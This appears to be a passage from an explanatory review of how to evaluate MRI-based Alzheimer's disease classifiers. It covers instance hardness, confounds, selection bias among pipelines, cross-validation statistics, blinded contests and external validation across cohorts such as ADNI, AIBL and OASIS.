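Instance hardness estimates the probability that a model will misclassify a particular person. To calculate it, researchers train several different algorithms, average the probabilities they assign to the person's actual label, and subtract that average from 1. If five models give a patient with AD probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 of having the disease, the average is 0.4 and the hardness is 0.6. Averaging hardness over everyone gives the hardness of the dataset, but a dataset with a moderate score may contain mostly people who are easy to classify and a few who are very hard.

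An estimate that takes less computation is the share of a person's nearest neighbours with a different label, as in the last column of the table of eight people. Patient D is the hardest case, with all three neighbours in the other class. Patient D might have an early or unusual form of the disease, or the diagnosis might be wrong, but the share alone doesn't show which.

The estimate of hardness depends on the choice of algorithms, since similar algorithms make similar mistakes. Wan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Data Complexity*, grouped 25 algorithms by behaviour and kept 11 that differed. They used these to estimate hardness for more than 33,000 pieces of code from 36 datasets in an unrelated field, software fault prediction. Most pieces were easy and a minority were very hard, mainly because the classes overlapped. No single method of preparing the data reduced complexity on every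 dataset.

Comparable studies of Alzheimer's cohorts seem to be rare or missing. The nearest medical example is *An analysis of 3D knee kinematic data complexity in knee osteoarthritis*, which scored the complexity of 62 measurements of knee movement in patients and people without symptoms. Its thresholds for low and high complexity came from the same data, so they rank the measurements against each other but do not indicate what accuracy to expect.

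### How accuracy falls within a single study

Comparing tasks within one study avoids many of the differences between studies. Diogo and colleagues applied the same procedure, which combined the votes of several simple algorithms, to four tasks in ADNI. They matched the test groups by age and used the latest diagnosis, made one to three years after the scan, as the label.

| Task | Chance | Balanced accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Equivalent *d* |
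|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD or control | 50% | 89.5% | 83.7–94.7% | 2.5 |
| AD or MCI | 50% | 79.1% | 71.0–86.2% | 1.6 |
| MCI or control | 50% | 62.6% | 54.0–71.0% | 0.6 |
| All three | 33% | 62.1% | 55.5–68.2% | – |

The abstract reports 90.6% for AD against controls alongside the 62.1% for three classes, but the 90.6% comes from a model trained and tested on ADNI and OASIS-3 together. The comparable ADNI figure is 89.5%.

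Overlap between the groups can by itself explain the three-way result. If controls are at 0, MCI at 0.6 and AD at 2.5 on a single scale, with cut-offs midway between neighbouring groups, the best average accuracy is about 63%. Real brains differ in more than one direction, so the close match with the reported result is partly luck.

Diogo and colleagues also kept people whose diagnosis changed after the scan, because excluding them could have inflated the results. These people made up 38 of the 164 test subjects. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model's Matthews correlation was 0.33 for them and 0.42 for people with stable diagnoses. The difference was not statistically significant, but 38 people are too few to rule out a large difference.

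Wen and colleagues found a similar gap between detecting AD and predicting progression. The table gives balanced accuracy for models trained on first-visit scans.

| Model | AD or control, validation | Stable or progressive MCI, validation | AD or control, test | Stable or progressive MCI, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, whole brain | 82% | 73% | 82% | 69% |
| Network, hippocampus | 88% | 77% | 89% | 74% |
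| Networks, 36 patches | 81% | 75% | 81% | 70% |
| Support vector machine | 88% | 70% | 88% | 75% |

Every model did worse at separating stable from progressive MCI than at separating AD patients from controls, by 6 to 18 points in validation and 11 to 15 on the ADNI test set. Wen and colleagues trained the support vector machine in the table only on AD patients and controls. When they trained it on stable and progressive MCI instead, it scored slightly lower in validation, at 68%. This suggests that people with progressive MCI have a milder version of the same atrophy, so more of them overlap with the stable group.

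### Atypical patients and other dementias

The AD class includes people whose brains shrink in different places. Witherow and colleagues cite estimates that at least 25% of cases begin without memory loss, often with problems in language, vision, behaviour or movement. In these cases the hippocampus may be relatively spared. The next table shows how well their random forests, given different inputs, distinguished these cases from impairment with other causes. F1 in the table is the prediction score, not the complexity measure.

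| Inputs | NACC, sensitivity | NACC, F1 score | ADNI, sensitivity | ADNI, F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal volume | 21% | 0.26 | 70% | 0.65 |
| MRI of many regions | 69% | 0.70 | 64% | 0.68 |
| Clinical data | 66% | 0.69 | 77% | 0.82 |
| MRI and clinical data | 69% | 0.73 | 77% | 0.83 |

Hippocampal volume was nearly useless in NACC but fairly informative in ADNI. In ADNI, the people without Alzheimer's had more hippocampal atrophy than the atypical patients, so the model may have learned that a preserved hippocampus indicated atypical Alzheimer's. The NACC sample had only 29 atypical patients, so its sensitivity figures are imprecise. Still, the same measurement can make one dataset look easy and another hard, depending on which other conditions are present.

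A task with many classes can also be easier than it sounds. *Differential diagnosis of neurodegenerative dementias* reports good to excellent separation of AD, frontotemporal dementia, Lewy body dementia and controls. But the inputs include the CDR, which can identify most controls without the scan. The data also come from four databases, including one that specialises in frontotemporal dementia and one in Parkinson's disease. If most patients with a given diagnosis came from one database, the model could have used scanner differences to tell the diagnoses apart.

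### Testing one model on less selected people

de Vos, Schouten and colleagues (2020), in *Pre-trained MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification models to classify memory clinic patients*, came close to measuring the effect of selection directly. They trained a model on anatomical MRI from 76 AD patients and 173 healthy controls in Graz, Austria. They then applied it to 189 people from four Dutch memory clinics, of whom 61 had AD, 61 had MCI and 67 had memory complaints but neither diagnosis.

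| Comparison | AUC | Equivalent *d* |
|---|---|---|
| AD or healthy control, Graz (cross-validation) | 0.94 | 2.2 |
| AD or memory complaints, clinics | 0.85 | 1.5 |
| AD or MCI, clinics | 0.70 | 0.7 |
| MCI or memory complaints, clinics | 0.69 | 0.7 |

The last three rows come from the same model and the same clinics, so the fall from 0.85 to 0.70 mainly shows how much harder it is to separate AD from MCI than from memory complaints. The fall from 0.94 to 0.85 has several possible causes: the clinic patients had milder dementia (mean MMSE 24.0, compared with 20.4 in Graz), the comparison group had memory complaints, and the scanners were different. De Vos and colleagues say they cannot separate these causes. They also excluded people with dementia from other causes, so even this sample was easier to classify than a real clinic's.

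An experiment that isolated the effect of selection would change who is in the test set and nothing else.

1. Train one pipeline on a fixed group of people and make no further changes to it.
2. Test it first on clear-cut cases, meaning patients with amyloid and a CDR of 1 or more, and controls with no amyloid and no memory complaint.
3. Add harder people in stages: patients with a CDR of 0.5, controls with memory complaints, people with other dementias or depression, and people with poor scans.
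4. At each stage, report accuracy for the whole test set and for the newly added people, along with *d* for the best measurement, N3 and the score of age alone.
5. Repeat the experiment with harder people in the training set too, keeping its size the same.

If accuracy fell about as fast as Φ(*d*/2), overlap alone could explain the drop. A faster fall would suggest that the model had relied on features found only in clear-cut cases. The patients should come from routine care, like those in *Accuracy of MRI Classification Algorithms in a Tertiary Memory Center* (2020). That study began with 282 patients whose diagnoses included AD, frontotemporal dementia, Lewy body dementia and depression, and excluded only seven, because of poor images or failed processing.

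### Datasets that are easy for the wrong reasons

A low complexity score shows that something separates the classes, but it may not be the disease. In OASIS-1, for example, age alone separates the classes with an AUC equivalent to a *d* of 1.5 in the full dataset but less than 0.1 among people aged 60 or over. Any measurement that changes with age will therefore make the full dataset look easier.

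Scanner settings can be an even stronger cue. Diogo and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of two common MRI protocols had produced a scan, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 99.2%. They therefore balanced the protocols across the diagnoses so that a model could not use the protocol to guess the diagnosis.

Repeated images of the same person make nearest-neighbour measures misleading too. In a collection with eight slices per brain, the nearest neighbour of most slices is another slice from the same brain, which always has the same label. N3 would be close to 0 even if researchers assigned the diagnoses to people at random. Excluding a person's other images from the search for the nearest neighbour avoids this. With random diagnoses and equal classes, N3 should then be about 0.5.

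A high score is also ambiguous, because wrong diagnoses place people among neighbours with a different label and so raise N1, N2 and N3. Researchers should therefore calculate the scores after matching for age and scanner, and on people with confirmed diagnoses where possible. They should also calculate F1 for age, and N3 using only site and scanner information, to see how much age, site and scanner make the dataset look easier.

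## Compare the result with earlier published results

Papers that propose a new model often include a table in which it has a higher accuracy than models from earlier studies. The difference may not reflect progress, because some datasets are much harder than others, and researchers divide, score and select their data in different ways. The new model may have had an easier test or a lucky sample, or its researchers may have tried many versions and reported the best.

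### What differs between the rows

Samper-González and colleagues report that studies of ADNI differ in the people selected, image preparation, the measurements taken from the images, the learning algorithm, the cross-validation procedure and the measure of success. They conclude that an objective comparison of the published results is almost impossible.

A single difference between studies, such as the ratio of patients to controls, can change which model ranks higher. Suppose a model correctly labels 80% of patients and 90% of controls. Its accuracy is 85% on 100 patients and 100 controls, but 89% on an AIBL sample of 72 patients and 442 controls. A second model that correctly labels 87% of each group would beat it on the first sample and lose on the second. Stricter selection of participants or a slice-level split can shift accuracy much further.

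A useful table gives, in each row, the task, the cohort, the number of people tested in each class, the unit by which the researchers divided the data, and the performance measure. If it gives only a name, a year, a method and a percentage, readers have to look up the rest before they can interpret the ranking.

### A 99% result that two teams could not reproduce

Cheng and Liu in 2017 and Manhua Liu and colleagues in 2018 ran the published code of Hosseini-Asl and colleagues and got 82% instead of 99% for AD against controls. According to Wen and colleagues, both teams used the code as a comparison for their own networks.

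Each team's own network reached 85% accuracy on MRI, three points above the rerun and 14 points below the published figure. A table copied from earlier papers would have made both networks look much worse than the earlier results.

Chance cannot explain the gap, because a model with a true accuracy of 82% would label at least 99 of 100 people correctly less than once in ten million tests. Wen and colleagues suspected that Hosseini-Asl and colleagues had put scans of the same person in both the training and test data, but the paper's description was too vague for them to be sure.

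Reruns can also make an old model look worse than it is, because researchers have little reason to spend weeks tuning a rival's method. The figure is plausible here because two teams arrived at it separately, and Wen and colleagues' own whole-brain network also scored 82% on its test set when trained on first-visit scans.

### Networks against a support vector machine

Even a fair comparison with earlier networks does not show whether the task needs a network at all. Wen and colleagues tested this by training a linear support vector machine on data from the same people as their networks. Its input was a map of how much grey matter lay at each point in a person's brain, aligned to a standard brain. They then ran every trained model on the same test subjects.

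The table gives balanced accuracy on the ADNI test set for models trained on scans from all of the training subjects' visits.

| Model | AD or control | Stable or progressive MCI |
|---|---|---|
| Network, whole brain | 85% | 73% |
| Network, hippocampus | 85% | 74% |
| Networks, 36 patches | 86% | 70% |
| Network, two-dimensional slices | 74% | – |
| Support vector machine | 87% | 76% |

The test set for the first task had 200 people, so gaps of one or two points between models could easily be due to chance. The support vector machine did about as well as the best networks. Wen and colleagues add that a more sophisticated network or classical method might do better.

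Differences between algorithms were also small in other comparisons. In *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models* (2025), Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on 51 brain measurements from 222 AD patients and 222 controls in ADNI. The classifiers' average accuracies ranged from 78% to 80%. In the studies they reviewed, Pellegrini and colleagues found little evidence that accuracy depended on the learning method.

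A paper that compares its network only with other networks leaves out simpler methods that might perform as well. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, also recommend including established clinical methods among the baselines, even ones that use no images.

### How much accuracy varies by chance

Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 test subjects correctly. Another 100 people from the same population would give a slightly different score. If the true accuracy is *a* and the number of people tested is *n*, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

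√( *a*(1 − *a*) / *n* )

With *a* = 0.9 and *n* = 100, the standard error is 0.03, or three percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 84% to 96%. The Wilson method, which Pellegrini and colleagues used, is more reliable when accuracy is near 100% and gives an interval of 83% to 94%.

The next table shows the margin on either side of the measured accuracy, using the simple formula.

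| People tested | Accuracy of 90% | Accuracy of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±8 points | ±12 points |
| 100 | ±6 points | ±8 points |
| 200 | ±4 points | ±6 points |
| 400 | ±3 points | ±4 points |
| 1,000 | ±2 points | ±3 points |

Harder tasks have wider margins, and halving the margin takes four times as many people.

When two studies each test 100 different people and both models are about 90% accurate, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about eight percentage points. A reported improvement from 90% to 94% is well within that margin.

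Testing both models on the same people gives a sharper comparison, because McNemar's test can then use only the people on whom the models disagree, who are the only ones that help show which model is better. Suppose model A is right about 90 of 100 people and model B about 94. The most favourable case for B is that it is right about everyone A gets right, plus four more. If the models were equally good, all four disagreements would favour the same model one time in eight, so even this case is weak evidence that B is better. Even if every disagreement favours the same model, at least six are needed to reach the usual 5% level.

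By the same reasoning, if two models give different diagnoses for 10% of people and one is truly two percentage points more accurate, a test needs about 960 people for the expected gap in accuracy to equal its 95% margin of error. Very few Alzheimer's test sets are that large.

### Why the spread across folds is a poor guide

Many papers report a result such as "86% ± 1%", where the second figure is the standard deviation across cross-validation folds. Readers often mistake it for a margin of error, and Wen and colleagues warn against this under their own results.

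A support vector machine trained on scans from every visit had accuracies of 86%, 86%, 88%, 87% and 85% on its five validation folds. Treating these as five independent measurements gives a margin of error of about one point. But the folds together contained about 466 people, and the formula for that many people gives a margin of about three points.

The five scores from five-fold cross-validation are not independent, because any two models share three-quarters of their training data. All five scores also depend on which people happened to join the cohort, so comparing the folds cannot show how much the scores would change with a different sample of people.

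Five folds are also too few to estimate the spread in accuracy well, so a paper's result could look precise or imprecise largely by luck. The whole-brain network, trained on first-visit scans of the same people, had fold accuracies from 74% to 90%.

*Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2018) reports simple experiments in which the error in cross-validated accuracy was about ±10 percentage points with 100 people, and the standard error across folds strongly underestimated it. The formula gives the same ten points when accuracy is near 50%, so studies of hard tasks face errors of that size.

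### Significance tests on cross-validation scores

To show that their model is better than another, researchers often run a paired t-test on the two models' fold scores. The test divides the average difference by its standard error, which shrinks as the number of scores grows. Suppose the new model is one point better on average, and the difference between the models has a standard deviation of five points across folds. Five folds give a t-value of 0.4, which is not significant. Repeating the five-fold procedure 100 times gives 500 scores and a t-value of 4.5, which looks highly significant even though the researchers have tested no additional people.

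Jafrasteh and colleagues measured how much this matters. They needed two models with no real advantage over each other, so they built them in pairs:

1. Train a simple linear classifier.
2. Generate a set of small random numbers, one for each of the classifier's weights.
3. Add the numbers to the weights to make model A, and subtract them to make model B.
4. Test both on the held-out fold, and continue through every fold and repetition.
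5. Run a significance test on the two sets of scores.

They did this 100 times for each combination of 2 to 50 folds and 1 to 10 repetitions, on three datasets, including the ADNI sample of 444 people. On another dataset, where the task was to tell boys from girls by their brain scans, the share of runs with a significant t-test result rose by an average of 49 percentage points when the number of repetitions went from one to ten.

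The random numbers stay the same within a run, so one of the two models may by chance be slightly better on that dataset, and not every significant result is false. The main problem is that whether a difference is significant depends on the number of folds and repetitions, which are unrelated to the models. A corrected t-test that accounts for the overlap between folds gave fewer significant results, but its results still depended on both settings.

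Researchers could exploit this without meaning to. Jafrasteh and colleagues compared the five real classifiers under 25 cross-validation arrangements, with four tests for each. On ADNI, some combinations of arrangement and test still produced a significant difference, although no two classifiers differed by more than two points.

They advise using McNemar's test or DeLong's test, which compares AUCs, because both depended less on the number of folds. They also suggest deciding beforehand how large an improvement would matter, for example five points, and judging the model by that threshold instead of by a p-value.

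### Choosing the best of 264 pipelines

A significance test usually compares two models, but researchers have often tried and discarded dozens of others before publishing one. The best score is partly luck, as it is when researchers choose settings by test accuracy, and will probably be lower on new people. Researchers call the expected drop selection bias.

In *Selection bias in the reported performances of AD classification pipelines*, Mendelson, Zuluaga and colleagues (2016) measured this bias using first-visit MRI scans from ADNI for 372 controls, 252 AD patients, 230 people with stable MCI and 135 who progressed to AD within 24 months.

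The study turned each scan into 48 sets of measurements. The measurements were volumes of brain regions or amounts of grey matter, the regions came from one of two brain atlases, and some sets covered only the temporal lobes. The study paired each set with six algorithms, including a support vector machine and a random forest. The random forest could not use 24 of the sets, which left 264 pipelines.

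To see what happens to a winner on new people, they needed a second group that had no influence on the choice. Each round of the experiment went as follows:

1. Draw two separate groups of equal size at random, with two patients (or people with progressive MCI) for every three controls (or people with stable MCI).
2. Estimate the accuracy of all 264 pipelines by cross-validation in each group.
3. Rank the pipelines by their accuracy in the first group, and look up how each one did in the second.
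4. Swap the groups, repeat the ranking and average the two results.

They ran 2,000 rounds for each group size, starting from 30 people. An invented example with three pipelines shows the calculation.

| Pipeline | Accuracy in group 1 | Accuracy in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 78% | 79% |
| B | 84% | 80% |
| C | 80% | 82% |

Pipeline B scores highest in group 1, at 84%, but gets 80% in group 2, a drop of four points. Pipeline C scores highest in group 2, at 82%, but gets 80% in group 1, a drop of two points. The average drop, three points, is the estimated bias in the top pipeline's score.

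In the real experiment, the bias was smaller for separating AD patients from controls. With 300 people, the pipelines' average accuracies ranged from 70% to 90%, so many of the differences were real. For predicting progression from MCI, the averages ranged only from 60% to 70%. With 160 people, the best pipeline appeared to beat the worst by about 16 points, but on new people the gap was about six points.

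Mendelson and colleagues plot the winner's bias but don't tabulate it, though it can be estimated from these two gaps. Luck accounted for ten of the 16 points. If it raised the best pipeline's score as much as it lowered the worst one's, the winner's score was about five points too high. They found that the bias is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people. On that basis, it would be about nine points with 50 people and two and a half with 640.

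Models trained on more people are better, but for predicting progression, the highest apparent accuracies came from the smallest groups. A team with 50 subjects could therefore publish a higher accuracy than a team with 160, despite having a worse model.

They also measured how much of the apparent improvement from trying more pipelines was real. For example, if a single pipeline scores 65% on average, and the best of a large collection appears to reach 73% but gets 68% on new people, three of the eight points are real. In the experiment, at most half of the improvement was real for predicting progression, at any group size. For separating AD patients from controls, most of it was real once the groups had more than about 150 people.

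Searching was still worthwhile, because adding more pipelines to the collection never led to a worse choice, and the true accuracy of the selected pipeline kept rising slowly. The error is publishing that pipeline's score on the same data used to select it.

The experiment was limited to fairly simple pipelines because the team could not reproduce the best published methods, and the team regards the effect sizes as indicative. Its groups were also all smaller than the largest recent studies. But researchers had already published hundreds of pipelines by then, so the field as a whole had searched at least as widely as the experiment did.

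Selection bias is hard to avoid even for a careful team. A team may test one pipeline, once, and still report a biased accuracy if it built the pipeline on ideas that researchers kept because they had done well on ADNI. Nested cross-validation over whole pipelines removes the bias from a team's own search, but not the bias from other teams' searches.

Mendelson and colleagues recommend repeating cross-validation many times with few folds, since this steadies the estimates and reduces how much luck inflates the best score. Their advice is compatible with the warning from Jafrasteh and colleagues. Repetition does not add people to the study, so researchers must not count the repeats as extra evidence in a significance test.

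### Accuracy and sample size in the literature

Larger studies should report higher accuracies, because more training data usually helps. If selection bias affected published results, small studies would tend to report the higher accuracies instead. Mendelson and colleagues checked 70 published results that used structural MRI alone, 55 for distinguishing AD from controls and 15 for predicting progression from MCI. Reported accuracy fell as sample size grew on both tasks, though the trend was statistically significant only for AD against controls. They call this tentative evidence of selection bias.

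Varoquaux and Cheplygina found the same pattern in 478 studies of Alzheimer's disease and MCI collected from six earlier reviews. Studies with more people tended to report lower accuracy, especially for telling stable from progressive MCI. They also found signs of real progress, since later studies with large samples did better than earlier ones.

Selection bias is only one explanation for the higher accuracy reported in small studies. Large samples usually come from many hospitals and include more varied patients, which makes the task harder. Small studies also have wider margins of error, so journals that prefer high accuracy will publish more of those that scored well by chance, even if every team tested a single pipeline.

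The pattern does not appear in every review. Pellegrini and colleagues found little evidence of a difference by study size, but they had excluded classification studies with fewer than 100 people, where the effect should be strongest.

### What reviews of MCI prediction found

The most detailed review of forecasting is *Predicting the progression of mild cognitive impairment using machine learning*, by Ansart, Epelbaum and colleagues (2021). They identified 172 articles, excluded those with 30 or fewer people in either group, and extracted 234 experiments from the rest.

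Ansart and colleagues found that 26.5% of the articles they reviewed used test data in training, for instance to choose measurements. Methodological problems were more common in experiments with better results, affecting 18.5% of those with an AUC below 0.75 and 36.4% of those with an AUC of 0.75 or higher.

They then plotted AUC against the number of people. The values varied widely in small studies. As samples grew, the highest fell and the lowest rose, and they seemed to converge at about 0.75. Ansart and colleagues suggest that this may be the true performance of current methods. Their search ended in December 2018, so it does not cover newer methods.

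In a statistical model of the 120 experiments that reported an AUC and had no identified fault, the type of algorithm had no significant effect on performance. FDG PET and tests of specific cognitive abilities seemed to improve performance, but neither effect remained significant after correction for the number of factors examined.

In ADNI, 71.6% of people with MCI have not progressed two years after joining, so a rule that predicts "no change" for everyone is 71.6% accurate over that period. Ansart and colleagues plotted this rule next to the published accuracies and found that most methods did no better than it for periods shorter than three years. Few of the papers reporting those accuracies had made this comparison.

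A model with 70% accuracy at two years can still be useful, because a rule that always predicts "no change" misses everyone who will progress. But a table that ranks forecasting models by plain accuracy should include "no change" as a row.

### Rerunning old methods on the same people

The most direct way to compare a new method with an older one is to run both on the same training and test subjects. Subject selection, diagnoses and the performance measure are then the same for both. Researchers should also tune both methods equally. If they try 20 settings of their own model but only the default setting of the older one, selection bias favours their own.

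Publishing each model's prediction for every test subject would let other researchers repeat the comparison without running either model. They could count the people each model classified correctly and the other got wrong, then apply McNemar's test to those counts.

Samper-González and colleagues built software that converts the ADNI, AIBL and OASIS datasets into one standard format and lets researchers replace one step of a pipeline while keeping the rest. With the other steps fixed, several choices that papers often present as improvements, including the brain atlas and image smoothing, made no difference, but the number of people used for training did.

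Fixed public splits make results even more comparable, because everyone uses the same training and test subjects. Wen and colleagues used one random division into folds for all their experiments and published the code. Results from a new method tested on that division can be compared directly with theirs.

A public test set becomes less reliable with repeated use, however. After 50 teams have reported results on the same 200 people, the best score is partly due to luck, as in the experiment with 264 pipelines. Researchers then need new test subjects, or diagnoses that only the organising team can see.

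### Blinded contests

In a blinded contest, organisers publish the scans but withhold the diagnoses. Entrants submit predictions, and the organisers score them all the same way. No entrant can tune a model on the withheld diagnoses, and poor results become public along with good ones.

CADDementia (Bron et al., 2015) was the first large contest of this kind for dementia. Entrants received 30 scans with diagnoses and 354 without, from several hospitals, and were asked to sort people into controls, MCI and AD. They could also train on other data, such as ADNI. Fifteen teams submitted 29 algorithms, and the best classified 63.0% of the scans correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing.

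Entrants had to estimate in advance how accurate their algorithms would be. Mendelson and colleagues note that all 29 estimates were too high, by almost 20 points on average. They add that entrants may estimate less carefully when they know an independent test will follow, so ordinary papers may exaggerate less. Part of the gap between estimated and actual accuracy may also come from the change of hospitals and scanners.

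In TADPOLE, a later contest, entrants used ADNI records to forecast the diagnosis, cognitive test score and ventricle volume of 219 people for each month of the next five years. The organisers used the strictest form of blinding, comparing the forecasts with data they collected after entries closed.

The organisers received 92 sets of forecasts from 33 teams. The best forecast of diagnosis had an AUC of about 0.93, and the best entries clearly beat simple rules at predicting both diagnosis and ventricle volume. That AUC is not comparable with the 0.75 for progression from MCI, because the contest also included people who were cognitively normal or already had dementia, and many of them kept the same diagnosis. Ansart and colleagues note that no entry predicted cognitive test scores over 18 months significantly better than a forecast of no change with random noise added.

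A contest winner's score is partly luck because it is the highest of many. CADDementia tested 29 algorithms on 354 scans, and at an accuracy near 63% the standard error is about 2.6 points. If the algorithms had been equally good and their errors independent, the winner would have scored about five points above its true accuracy. The actual effect is smaller because all the algorithms classified the same scans, so their errors were not independent.

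Varoquaux and Cheplygina measured this kind of luck in eight medical-imaging contests on Kaggle, which scores every entry on two separate test sets. They compared the usual change in an entry's score between the two sets with the gap between the winner and an entry at the edge of the top 10%. In five contests, the change was larger than the gap, so the ranking at the top was mostly noise. In a sixth, scores fell on the second set by more than the gap. Only two contests had winners who were clearly better. Varoquaux and Cheplygina recommend test sets of at least several hundred people and ideally thousands.

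Samper-González and colleagues call contests a "static" assessment because the data and methods are fixed at the time of the contest. Cohorts such as ADNI keep growing, and a method published a year later can be scored only if the organisers still accept entries. If they do, teams can submit repeatedly, learn from each score which changes help, and gradually gain information about the hidden diagnoses. Kaggle addresses this by using two test sets, one for the scores entrants see during the contest and the other for the final ranking.

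## Test the model on other cohorts and in clinics

Even a blinded contest can overstate a model's accuracy if the test subjects come from the same cohort as the training data, because the model can rely on that cohort's peculiarities. External validation means testing a finished model on a cohort that was not used to build it, for example training on ADNI and testing on AIBL. Accuracy often falls, for several possible reasons besides a bad model.

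### What changes between cohorts

People held out from ADNI were recruited in the same way, diagnosed by the same criteria and scanned under the same protocol as the people in the training set. A model that depends on any of these shared conditions will still pass an internal test. In a second cohort, the patients may be milder or older, clinicians may distinguish MCI from dementia differently, and the scanners may produce images with different contrast.

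A scanner difference can lower accuracy even if the model still ranks people as well. Suppose the scores of patients and controls follow bell curves with the same spread, the two averages are two standard deviations apart, and the cut-off is midway between them. Balanced accuracy is 84%. At a new hospital, a different scanner makes the software slightly underestimate the size of every hippocampus, which raises everyone's score by one standard deviation. The model now detects 98% of patients but labels half of the controls as patients, so balanced accuracy falls to 74%. The AUC is 0.92 at both hospitals, and raising the cut-off by one standard deviation would restore the 84%.

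A few extra measurements help to separate the possible causes of a drop.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The score already falls on untouched people from the training cohort | Overfitting, or selection of the luckiest model |
| Balanced accuracy falls but the AUC does not | Everyone's scores have shifted, perhaps because of the scanner |
| A model trained and tested within the new cohort also scores low | The new cohort is harder, or its labels are less reliable |
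| A model trained within the new cohort scores much higher | The first model relied on features specific to its own cohort |
| Most new errors are patients with a CDR of 0.5 | Milder patients, or a looser definition of AD |

### Models trained on ADNI, tested on AIBL and OASIS

Wen and colleagues ran their networks and support vector machine on all three cohorts without retraining. They chose AIBL because its entry criteria and scans resemble ADNI's, and OASIS-1 because its criteria and scans differ. The table gives balanced accuracy for the models trained on first-visit scans.

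| Model | AD or control, ADNI test | AD or control, AIBL | AD or control, OASIS | Stable or progressive MCI, ADNI test | Stable or progressive MCI, AIBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 88% | 88% | 70% | 75% | 60% |
| Network, whole brain | 82% | 83% | 67% | 69% | 52% |
| Network, hippocampus | 89% | 84% | 69% | 74% | 60% |
| Networks, 36 patches | 81% | 81% | 64% | 70% | 64% |
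| Network, two-dimensional slices | 76% | 76% | 65% | – | – |

In separating AD patients from controls, every model kept most of its accuracy on AIBL but lost 11 to 20 points on OASIS. Training on scans from all visits gave the same pattern. Overfitting to individuals cannot explain the OASIS result, because the models did about as well on untouched ADNI subjects as in validation. Chance cannot explain it either, because the margin of error for the 154 people in the OASIS sample is about seven points.

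The good AIBL result may be partly due to a lucky choice of cohort. AIBL's patients had a mean MMSE of 20.6, compared with 23.2 in ADNI, so they were further into the disease and probably easier to recognise. A model could have lost accuracy because the scanners were different and regained it because the patients were sicker.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the models did badly on OASIS because anyone with a CDR above 0 counts as having AD there. They did not test this, but their figures allow a rough check. In OASIS, 72% of the patients had a CDR of 0.5, compared with 48% in ADNI. If the support vector machine had a sensitivity and a specificity of 88% on ADNI and detected every patient with a CDR of 1 or more, it must have detected 75% of those with a CDR of 0.5. With the same detection rates and specificity, its sensitivity on OASIS would be 82% and its balanced accuracy 85%. The different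 mix of severity would account for only about three of the 18 points.

The looser labelling could still explain more if OASIS patients with a CDR of 0.5 are milder than ADNI patients with the same score, because ADNI's clinicians would have diagnosed some of these OASIS patients with MCI. But if specificity stayed at 88%, the model would have had to miss two-thirds of the OASIS patients with a CDR of 0.5 for its accuracy to fall to 70%.

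Two other findings suggest that the scans contributed. In the small experiment by Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues, one of the same team's networks labelled eight of ten older OASIS-1 controls as patients. A loose definition of AD cannot explain these errors, because all the controls had a CDR of 0. Wen and colleagues also used a program to check how well the preparation software had lined up each scan with a standard brain. They excluded 39 of 193 OASIS scans (20%), compared with 30 of more than 6,000 from ADNI, so the OASIS images evidently differ in some way that makes them harder for the software to process. Wen and colleagues published the sensitivity and specificity of every model online, so other researchers can check which group the errors came from.

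The models' forecasts of progression from MCI did not carry over to AIBL. Balanced accuracy ranged from 44% to 68% across all the models, including those trained on scans from every visit, while guessing would give 50%. Wen and colleagues suspect that age is the reason, because AIBL's participants with MCI were about four years older than ADNI's. This explanation is also untested, but running the models on only the older ADNI participants would be a simple test.

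They also point out that only 33 people in AIBL qualified for this task, 13 stable and 20 progressive. Misclassifying one stable person lowers balanced accuracy by nearly four points, and the margin of error on a score of 60% is about 17 points. All eight AIBL scores are compatible with a true balanced accuracy of 60%, and several are compatible with the roughly 73% the models achieved on ADNI. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the forecasts fail in Australia and no evidence that they work there.

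### Cross-cohort tests in recent studies

More recent work shows a similar difference between diagnosis and forecasting. *An interpretable machine learning framework with data-informed imaging biomarkers (2026)* reports an external AUC of 0.871 for separating AD patients from people with subjective cognitive decline, who complain of memory problems but score normally on tests. The external AUC was 0.666 for predicting which people with MCI would progress. If the scores follow bell curves, these AUCs correspond to best possible balanced accuracies of about 79% and 62%.

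Some models perform almost as well on a new cohort. Shim and Baek (2026), in *Alzheimer’s Disease Classification Using Population-Referenced Brain Volumetric Percentiles*, expressed the volumes of 95 brain regions as percentiles of a reference population. A hippocampus at the third percentile, for example, is smaller than 97% of those in the reference group. Without retraining, their classifier had an AUC above 0.960 on both ADNI and a separate Korean cohort, with a gap of 0.018. Percentiles put every region on a common scale, which may be why the model transferred well. This is good evidence that a model can work in a new country and on new scanners. It may do worse in a clinic if the Korean patients and controls were clear-cut cases. Shim works for a company, so a test by researchers without a commercial interest would be useful.

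An external cohort can be too small to reveal a large drop in performance. *Small-Data Deep Learning for Alzheimer-Spectrum Classification from Structural MRI* reports that a network trained on OASIS-1 had an AUC of 0.745 internally and 0.748 on OASIS-2, and treats this as successful replication on a fully independent cohort. But OASIS-2 contributed only 13 AD patients, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.63 to 0.87, so the true AUC could be 0.1 lower than the internal one. The two releases also come from the same research centre, so the scanner and protocol changed but the recruiters and diagnostic approach probably did not. Anyone repeating the test should check that no participant is in both releases.

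The internal test can also be too small. *Weakly Supervised MRI-Based Classification of Alzheimer's Disease Using Clinical Pseudo-Labels* trained on 300 people from ADNI, held out 57 for the internal test, and tested externally on AIBL, NACC and the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running community study. With 57 people, an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about eight points, so a fall to 85% elsewhere could not be distinguished from chance variation. The paper also keeps each cohort's own diagnoses, so it describes its task as recognising clinically defined groups, not the underlying disease.

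Some external cohorts cannot be used to test whether a model detects Alzheimer's disease (AD). *Predicting categorical and continuous Alzheimer's disease outcomes from a single MRI scan* describes a model trained on ADNI and a group of healthy young adults, then tested on DLBS, a study of healthy ageing in Dallas that has no patients with established AD. Such a test can still reveal false alarms among healthy people.

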